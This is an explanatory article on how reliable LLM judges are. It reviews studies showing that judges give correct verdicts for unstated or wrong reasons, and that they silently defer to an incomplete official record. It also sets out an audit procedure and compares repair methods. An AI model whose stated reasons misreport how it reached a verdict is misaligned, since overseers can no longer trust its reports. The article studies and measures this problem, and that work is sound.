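Training judges on reasons still seems to help. When the reward multiplied the score for reasons by the score for the verdict, judges beat those trained on verdicts alone by 3 points on one benchmark and 7 on another. But a judge rewarded for writing the reasons experts write will probably write them whether or not it relies on them.

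### A right flag for a wrong reason

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) scores the judges' stated reasons and uses matched controls, which are nearly identical items where the same complaint would be wrong. The judges check whether an RFC (a numbered document that sets out internet standards) cited in an answer is still in force. The publisher's index records which RFCs have replaced which.

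RFC 6312, for example, gave advice on mobile networks in July 2011. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later, with the same title and abstract. The judge receives both documents, a question about which one specifies this advice as of a certain date, and an answer to check.

| Item | Date in the question | Answer cites | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | October 2026 | RFC 6312 | Flag as replaced |
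| Control | October 2026 | RFC 6342 | Pass |
| Date control | Before RFC 6342 existed | RFC 6312 | Pass |

A fourth item, the decoy, cites an older RFC that a newer one has updated but not replaced, so the judge should pass it.

The judge picks its reason from a fixed list. If it flags the fault but wrongly gives "content error" as the reason, Shah and colleagues count a miss, although checking only the verdict would count a success. The difference matters most when the judge has little information. In a pilot with 24 faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation and objected to all 24, but gave the right reason for only 11.

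Even a correct stated reason doesn't show which criterion a judge used. Qwen2.5-32B, shown both documents, flagged 42 of 48 faults and correctly said that the cited RFC had been replaced. It also objected to the dates in 43 of the 48 date controls, where the same citation was correct. Its stated reason for flagging the faults was accurate, but it evidently objected to old documents without comparing the dates, which only the matched controls revealed.

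The four newer judges in the main test did much better, with zero to three such false alarms on the date controls. But they flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 decoys, and every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. They may treat similarity as a sign that one document replaced the other. That is often sensible with RFCs, and it would give the right verdict and the right reason for RFC 6312.

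The researchers then added a line from an official-looking record. The record was missing some replacements, so the line listed the old document as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught for the right reason.

| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
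| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With the unqualified record, the four judges together missed 77 faults, and in 75 cases they passed the answer without comment. Trusting an official record is reasonable, but nothing in their replies indicated that they had based their verdicts on it.

This silence was partly due to the reply format, at least for Gemini. When the list of reasons included a conflict between the record and the evidence, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults. The other judges chose it three times or fewer. A judge may therefore notice something but leave it out because the format has no place for it. GPT-4o was similarly limited when a reference answer was absurd, because it could return only a grade.

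### Disabling parts of the model

If a judge's explanations are unreliable, one could examine its computation instead. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) does this for five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on tasks that include judging grammar, comparing the meaning of two sentences and rating reviews.

The method starts with two prompts of equal length, one containing a text that deserves a high rating and one a text that deserves a low rating. The model's expected rating is

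expected rating = Σ r × Pr(rating r)

The researchers estimate how much each connection between the model's components contributes to the difference in expected rating between the two prompts. The connections that contribute most form a "judge circuit". In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, the researchers recovered nearly all of the difference by restoring at most 200 connections from the first prompt while the model processed the second.

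Feldhus and colleagues repeated this with prompts that asked for a label, such as "yes" or "no". They call the components that appeared in both circuits the latent evaluator. The other components seem to turn the assessment into a particular kind of answer.

Setting the output of the latent evaluator's components to zero destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, this generally damaged factual knowledge less than disabling an equal number of random components did. But judging and factual knowledge aren't fully separate. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48%, compared with about 20% for the random components. The comparison also probably makes the latent evaluator look more specialized than it is, because random components can come from early layers, which everything later depends on, while the latent evaluator lies mostly in the middle and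 late layers.

The researchers also copied the latent evaluator's activity from a prompt that deserved five stars into a yes-or-no prompt where the answer should be "no". On RewardBench, this changed the answer to "yes" in 100% of cases with Qwen2.5-7B, 41% with Qwen2.5-14B, and 5% with Gemma-3-27B, though from only a few pairs. The researchers attribute the failures to the final, format-specific stage, but acknowledge that the copied activity may itself have been specific to the rating format.

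So for some models, changing the output format may change the answer without changing the underlying assessment. That would fit Gemma-4-31B's behavior on reversed scales, where many scores changed but accuracy stayed about the same. The paper's opening example is less persuasive. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, then answered "no" when asked if they were similar. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the two answers don't clearly conflict.

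### What would show that the judge used a criterion

The circuit study doesn't show whether a judge uses its rubric, because it never changes the criterion while keeping the text fixed. A judge that ignored every rubric would also need a circuit that turns text into a score.

A better experiment would put the criterion before the response. Because the model reads from left to right, its activity at the criterion's words then can't contain anything about the response. The researchers would run the judge with two criteria, one about when to see a doctor and one about home care, and copy some of that activity from the second run into the first. Two responses would be enough to illustrate the test:

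| Response | Verdict under the doctor criterion | Verdict after copying from the home-care criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Offer plenty of fluids, dress her lightly and let her rest." | No | Yes |
| "Take her to a doctor if she has trouble breathing." | Yes | No |

The verdicts have to move in opposite directions, because if both became "yes", the copied activity might only be pushing the judge toward approval. The transfer test above can't rule this out, since its activity came from a prompt that already deserved the top score.

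Copying all the activity would have the same effect as swapping the criterion's text, so the experiment has to work when only a small set of components is copied. The same components should also work when the criterion is paraphrased, and disabling them should stop the judge from applying that criterion without changing its other verdicts. No published study of LLM judges seems to have shown this.

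### What explanations are still good for

An explanation can support a verdict even if it doesn't describe how the judge reached it. o3 objected that at least two of response A's ads were 110 to 120 characters long, which anyone can check. The first ad has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them, so the rubric's author also needs to decide whether hashtags count. A claim like "Response B is more engaging" can't be checked this way. Requiring evidence doesn't guarantee a sound verdict, though. When Brown and colleagues required Claude Sonnet 4.6 to cite a specific observation for each requirement, the false expert note still reversed 16% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%.

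A stated reason is also a testable prediction. If the fever advice failed because it didn't say when to see a doctor, adding that information should change the verdict to "yes". If the verdict stays "no", the stated reason was at best incomplete.

Asking another model whether an explanation is correct is a poor way to check whether it is faithful. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges reviewed explanations of why a request had been denied. They rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and the ratings barely separated faithful from unfaithful explanations (AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). A more specific question worked far better for at least one judge, Luna, which reached an AUROC of 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved.

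Explanations can also reveal mistakes that the verdict alone doesn't show. If the judge confirms that all 200 rows are present and then fails the work, a person should look at the case. A person should also look when the judge's explanation includes a requirement that isn't in the rubric, such as the word "necessary" in the answer that Claude Opus 4.7 failed. Finding no such mistake does little to prove that the judge followed the rubric, since GPT-4o's explanations looked sensible while the labels were changing its verdicts.

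Writing reasons can also improve the verdict. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges generally became less consistent when they had to answer without first giving reasons, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly on the harder comparisons. With a weaker judge, it's worth asking for reasons before the verdict even if nobody will read them.

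## How can a team test its own judge, and what can it do about a failure?

A judge's explanations can't settle whether it followed its rubric, so a team has to edit the rubric and compare the verdicts. This procedure combines the counterfactual rubric swap with checks for the effects of wording and randomness.

1. Pick one criterion and collect texts near its boundary, about half of which meet it. An answer that is excellent or terrible in every respect is a poor test, because a judge can get it right from a general impression.
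2. Write an exact reversal, so that every text meets one version of the criterion and fails the other. Limits are the easiest to reverse, since the opposite of "at most 150 words" is "more than 150 words". Adding "not" also works, but some judges may stumble over the double negative in answering "no" to "does not explain".
3. Write a paraphrase, and an irrelevant edit about as large as the reversal, such as a new title and date for the rubric.
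4. Ask two people who know the subject which verdict each version demands, without showing them the judge's output. Set aside the texts on which they disagree, and count them, because a large number suggests an unclear rubric.
5. Run the original prompt twice and each edited prompt at least once, with the model version and settings the team uses in its real work.
6. Shuffle the calls, so that a change to the model halfway through doesn't affect only one version of the prompt. If the judge compares two answers, randomize which comes first.
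7. Report each criterion separately.

Boundary texts may be scarce in ordinary data, but a language model can make them. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Terra edit its own answers to health questions, changing as little as possible to make an answer pass or fail chosen criteria. For the fever advice, this would produce two answers that differ only by a sentence on when to see a doctor. The model may not make the requested edit, so people should label the edited texts too.

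Teams often skip the repeat run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that studies of LLM judges often don't measure a judge's agreement with itself, which it calls "self-reliability". Another common mistake is to audit a judge on the texts used to improve its prompt. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends revising the prompt until the judge's verdicts match people's, then testing the judge on new inputs. The audit texts should be among those new inputs.

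A team can use existing software for some of this work. *Autorubric* lets a team define weighted criteria in code and grade with one or more judges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, provides a tool for testing judges.

### An invented audit of 200 texts

Suppose a team audits a judge that grades advice to parents. The team picks four criteria and 50 answers for each, then runs five versions of the prompt on every answer, which takes 1,000 calls. These figures are invented.

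| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that should change | Verdicts that changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeat run) | 0 | 12 (6%) | 3% to 10% |
| Irrelevant edit | 0 | 13 (6.5%) | 4% to 11% |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 18 (9%) | 6% to 14% |
| Reversal | 200 | 130 (65%) | 58% to 71% |

Reversing the criteria changed ten times as many verdicts as the irrelevant edit, so the judge does respond to the meaning of the rubric. But it gave the same verdict under opposite criteria for 70 of the 200 answers, and one of the two verdicts on each of those answers must be wrong.

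The 65% also overstates sensitivity, because a change counts only if both verdicts are right. In this audit, both verdicts were wrong in 14 of the 130 changes. That leaves 116 correct pairs and a sensitivity of 58% (interval 51% to 65%).

The results for each criterion are more useful than the total.

| Criterion (50 answers each) | Changed on repeat | Changed by paraphrase | Changed by reversal | Right both times |
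|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | 3 | 46 | 45 (90%) |
| Gives a dose for the child's weight | 3 | 4 | 44 | 41 (82%) |
| Makes no unsupported claim | 4 | 6 | 29 | 21 (42%) |
| Contains no words of reassurance | 3 | 5 | 11 | 9 (18%) |

The judge handles the first two criteria well. On unsupported claims, 8 of the 29 changes went the wrong way, so the judge probably has trouble telling which claims have support. On reassurance, it gave 39 of the 50 answers the same verdict whether the rubric forbade kind words or required them. That looks like prior bias, since most people like some reassurance in advice to a worried parent. A longer explanation of the criterion might help with unsupported claims but probably wouldn't help much with reassurance.

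### How many texts are enough?

The paraphrase changed 9% of verdicts and the repeat run 6%. To check whether the difference is more than chance, the team should use McNemar's test, which compares the two runs text by text, since both cover the same answers. Suppose 8 verdicts changed in both runs, 10 only under the paraphrase and 4 only on the repeat. The 8 that changed in both don't help to separate an effect of the paraphrase from chance. If the paraphrase had no effect, each of the other 14 would be equally likely to have changed in either run. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would then happen 18% of the time, so the team hasn't shown that the wording matters.

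The team can't tell from the totals alone whether the paraphrase made a real difference, because that depends on how many verdicts changed in both tests. If all 12 verdicts that changed on the repeat also changed under the paraphrase, 6 would have changed only under the paraphrase and none only on the repeat. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 3% of the time. With no overlap, the split would be 18 to 12, and the probability would be 36%. At the rates in the example, the team would need about 600 texts for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of three percentage points.

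A paraphrase can also hide its own effect by making the judge steadier. Say the judge passes a certain answer 80% of the time under the original wording and always passes it under the paraphrase. Two runs of the original disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, but the original and the paraphrase disagree only 20% of the time. The paraphrase has changed how the judge treats this answer, yet the usual subtraction gives −12 points. Running the paraphrase twice as well solves this. If p and q are the judge's pass rates for the answer under the two wordings, then

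disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within each wording = (p − q)²

In this example, the left side is 20% − 16% = 4%, or 0.2². It can't be negative except through sampling error, so opposite effects on different answers don't cancel.

For a single rate, such as the 65% of verdicts that changed under the reversal, the margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p at 0.65 and 200 texts, that is 6.6 points. (The intervals in the table use Wilson's version of the formula, which works better for rates near 0 or 1.) Solving for n with a margin of 5 points gives

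n = 1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.05² ≈ 350

A team that wants this precision for every criterion needs about 350 texts for each, and more if many are edited versions of the same answer. Fewer texts are often enough. With 50 per criterion, the interval is 79% to 96% for the doctor criterion and 10% to 31% for reassurance, which is enough to decide which criterion needs work.

### Checks that would miss the problem

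Google published advice on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends running the judge several times on the same output, comparing it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and using more than one judge. Google suggests a separate evaluator for each criterion and at least two different models.

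This is sensible advice, but none of these checks changes the rubric. The invented judge agrees with itself 94% of the time, so it would probably pass the stability check. The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, so kappa exposes that failure, but not a judge that grades general quality instead of following the rubric. The two judges in the earlier example each agreed with people 80% of the time. If the people and both judges each passed half of the answers, both judges would have a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

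Adding a second model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that models can agree because they share a bias or a preference for one position in a list of options. Two judges that favor reassurance would agree on most of the 39 answers that the invented judge got wrong.

Lagonsin also reports Google's view that large swings between runs suggest an ambiguous rubric, but a high temperature or a weak model can also cause them. Trying a clearer criterion, a lower temperature and a stronger model one at a time would show the cause.

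### What a pass leaves open

A judge that passes this audit may still misuse the rubric's weights, because the audit tests criteria one at a time. To test the weights, the team can choose texts that do well on one criterion and badly on another, such as accuracy and style, and have the judge score them before and after the two weights are swapped. The ranking of the texts should reverse.

The audit also provides little evidence about cases people disagree on, since step 4 sets them aside. Its results may not hold for kinds of text outside the sample either. A judge that follows a rubric for advice about fevers may not follow one for contracts, or even one for advice about chest pain, where its built-in preferences may be stronger.

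A new model version can make an earlier test of the judge out of date. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the judge of factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the tools hadn't become worse. A team can quickly check whether a judge has changed by rerunning it on a fixed audit set, because the texts and their correct verdicts stay the same.

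Finally, a judge can follow a bad rubric perfectly. Skalnes and colleagues had three models write rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions, then edited answers to pass every criterion in the model-written rubric. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, the edits didn't raise the answers' scores on the experts' rubrics, and with rubrics from Opus 5 they raised them only slightly. Editing answers to fail the model-written rubrics lowered their scores on the experts' rubrics substantially. Such rubrics may be useful for noticing when answers get worse, but poor as a target for improvement.

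### Fixed checklists and quoted evidence

Before building anything, a team should rerun the audit with a stronger model, preferably a reasoning model, since these did much better in several of the tests above. Other repairs are more limited. A stricter prompt helped one of Uyar's two judges and hurt the other, averaging over both directions of a scale mostly reduces noise, and consistency training can make verdicts agree without making them correct. Training on boundary pairs addresses the problem most directly, because the correct answer depends on which policy the monitor receives.

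RULERS, from Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, leaves the model alone and controls how it applies the rubric, in three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist once. Software then locks the checklist, and the judge uses the same one for every text.
2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. Software checks the evidence where it can, for example by confirming that a quotation really occurs.
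3. A regression converts the results into final scores, using 200 texts that people have already scored.

RULERS scores one quality, such as organization, by adding up the marks on its checklist items and dividing by the maximum possible total. Marks of 2, 1, 2 and 0 give 5/8. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 5 × 5/8 ≈ 4.1, which rounds to 4.

The table shows how closely GPT-4o-mini's scores agree with human scores, measured by a version of kappa that counts an error of two points four times as much as an error of one. The middle column shows the agreement after the judge's ordinary scores are adjusted using the same 200 human scores, without the checklist or the evidence.

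| Texts | Ordinary scoring | Ordinary scoring, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Descriptions of data (WebNLG) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The adjustment alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the improvement. The rest of the improvement is large for the two sets of essays, but for summaries it is 0.033, about the size of the standard error. Two Llama judges did slightly better on summaries with a rival checklist method.

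The evidence that quotations themselves improve agreement is weak. Removing the quotation step lowered agreement by 0.02 on both sets of essays and on summaries, and by 0.05 on descriptions of data, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04. Quotations are still worth having, because people can check a verdict much faster when the relevant passage is in front of them.

None of this shows that RULERS makes a judge more responsive to the rubric. Hong and colleagues tested a "reversed" rubric, but it only lists the same criteria in the opposite order, so it measures invariance. A real reversal would also be harder with RULERS because its last stage learns how people scored texts under one rubric, and a rubric with opposite criteria would need 200 new human scores. Because the checklist is locked, any misreading in it affects every text. RULERS seems best suited to a team that grades thousands of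 texts under a rubric that rarely changes. The judges tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, which are all old now, and newer models may benefit less.

### Training a judge

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) trains a small judge, Qwen3-8B, on pairs of nearly identical responses. For each labeled response, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a version that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two in both orders, and the pair enters the training data only if R1 gives the intended answer both times. The judge learns both to grade single responses and to say which response in a pair meets the criterion.

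Pairs help because unrelated responses differ in many ways at once. A judge that sees safe answers about cooking and unsafe ones about weapons might learn to recognize the topic. If two answers about the same weapon differ only in whether they give instructions, the topic can't explain the label.

Ordinary training on single responses raised the average F1 from 74.5 to 87.9 across six criteria, including hallucination, safety and the correctness of answers. With the pairs, it was 90.4. The pairs helped on all six criteria, by 1.0 to 4.7 points and by 2.5 on average. The reported spread comes from repeated runs of the same trained models, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the models were retrained.

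The trained judge also beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three large models, by 11.8 points on average. This is partly because it was trained on examples labeled the same way as the test, while the large models had only a prompt. GPT 5.6 scored just 35.9 at recognizing AI-written text. On the criterion about tool parameters, GPT 5.6 and Gemini both beat the trained judge.

This method has a basic limitation for a team whose judge neglects its rubric. Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate set of weights for each criterion, so each judge saw only one criterion in training and could ignore it in the prompt without doing any worse. That may be fine for a company that applies one rule millions of times, but reversing the criterion might not change the verdict. To teach a judge to read the rubric, a team should train it on pairs that keep the response the same but change the criterion.

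*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does vary the rubric, and it trains a judge in three stages. The first teaches the model to judge from a rubric in the prompt, the second penalizes verdicts that depend on answer order, length or formatting, and the third rewards agreement between scoring answers separately and comparing them. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with human labels on the PandaLM test set 76.8% of the time, up from about 70% for Qwen3-VL-8B before this training. Its scores matched its comparisons in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6%.

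Leaving out any one stage lowered agreement by 1.1 to 3.4 points across three test sets. These effects are hard to separate from noise, because the untrained model's score differs by up to 2.4 points between two of the paper's comparisons. Leaving out the rubric stage lowered agreement by 2.5 to 2.9 points, but this is weak evidence that the stage makes a judge more sensitive to the rubric, since agreement can rise for many reasons. The second stage could even do harm if it taught a judge to ignore small edits in general, because the difference between "at most 150 words" and "more than 150 words" is also a small edit. A reversal test before and after training would show whether the judge had become more or less sensitive to the rubric.

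### Doing the weighting in code

If the judge scores each criterion correctly but gets the overall score wrong, the team can have software calculate the overall score from the criterion scores and their weights. This removes any mismatch between criterion scores and overall verdicts, such as the one Feuer and colleagues reported.

A team that has saved the old criterion scores can measure the benefit without calling the judge again. It recalculates the totals in code and counts the decisions that change. In the earlier example of four essays, with a pass mark of 60, the graceful but inaccurate essay would now fail and the accurate one would pass. If few decisions change, the problem is in the criterion scores, which code can't fix.

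### Softening the rubric in production

MagicSchool's judges flagged far too much. Each judge checks for one kind of failure, such as false claims or excessive praise, and analysts use its flags to decide whether to change the product. A second model reviewed 140,000 flagged failures from six months of use and disagreed with 94% of them.

The team made three kinds of changes, in a different combination for each judge. It chose among three models. It ran most judges several times on each response, up to five, and flagged the response only if every run failed it. It also softened most of the rubrics by telling judges to pass anything that was a judgment call, to fail a response only if the fault dominated it, or to judge the response as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a list.

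On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. People, helped by fixed rules for the earlier flags, judged 24 of the original flags and 43 of the later ones correct, so the share of correct flags rose from 0.6% to 49%. But 30 of those 43 came from two judges that look for cut-off or malformed responses. For the other 19 judges, 13 of 58 flags (22%) were correct, which is still a large improvement for the analysts who read them.

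Some of the original false alarms came from the rubric rather than the judge. Under the rubric for excessive praise, a response failed if it had at least three phrases of praise in a short span. A tutor who praised a student's specific successes and then suggested a correction could break this rule. A judge that flagged such a response was following its rubric, so the right fix was to change the rubric.

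An instruction to pass every judgment call is different, because it changes what counts as a failure. It reduces flags almost by definition, but some of the responses it lets through will be real, if moderate, failures. Requiring several runs to agree before failing a response can also let real failures through. If runs were independent, a judge that wrongly fails a good response 30% of the time would do so three runs in a row only 2.7% of the time, but a judge that catches a subtle failure 80% of the time would catch it three runs in a row only 51% of the time. Repeating the judgment also doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake in every run.

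As a safeguard, the team assembled 570 synthetic examples of severe failures. Language models helped to generate them, people reviewed every one, and the final judges caught them all. With n cases and no misses, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is

0.025^(1/n)

which is 95.4% for the judge with 79 cases and only 73.5% for the one with 12. The set excludes borderline cases, so it can't show how many moderate failures now pass. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this acceptable because a separate system moderates conversations as they happen, and they say that the rule requiring every run to fail would be wrong for that system. A safety monitor that blocks harmful content shouldn't copy it.

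The results also don't show which of the three changes did the most, because the team didn't test every combination. The judge that checks whether a tutor steers students back to the task had none of the three softening edits, yet its flags fell from 1.69% of cases to zero after a switch to Claude Haiku 4.5 with four runs. This hints that changing the model and repeating runs can reduce flags without those edits. The team chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases, so all the rates may look better than they would on new cases.

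Five more judges, which check responses against long and varied sets of instructions, never became good enough to use. Their best versions still flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of the test cases. Rohlfs and colleagues now prefer to decide which instructions matter most and build a separate judge for each.
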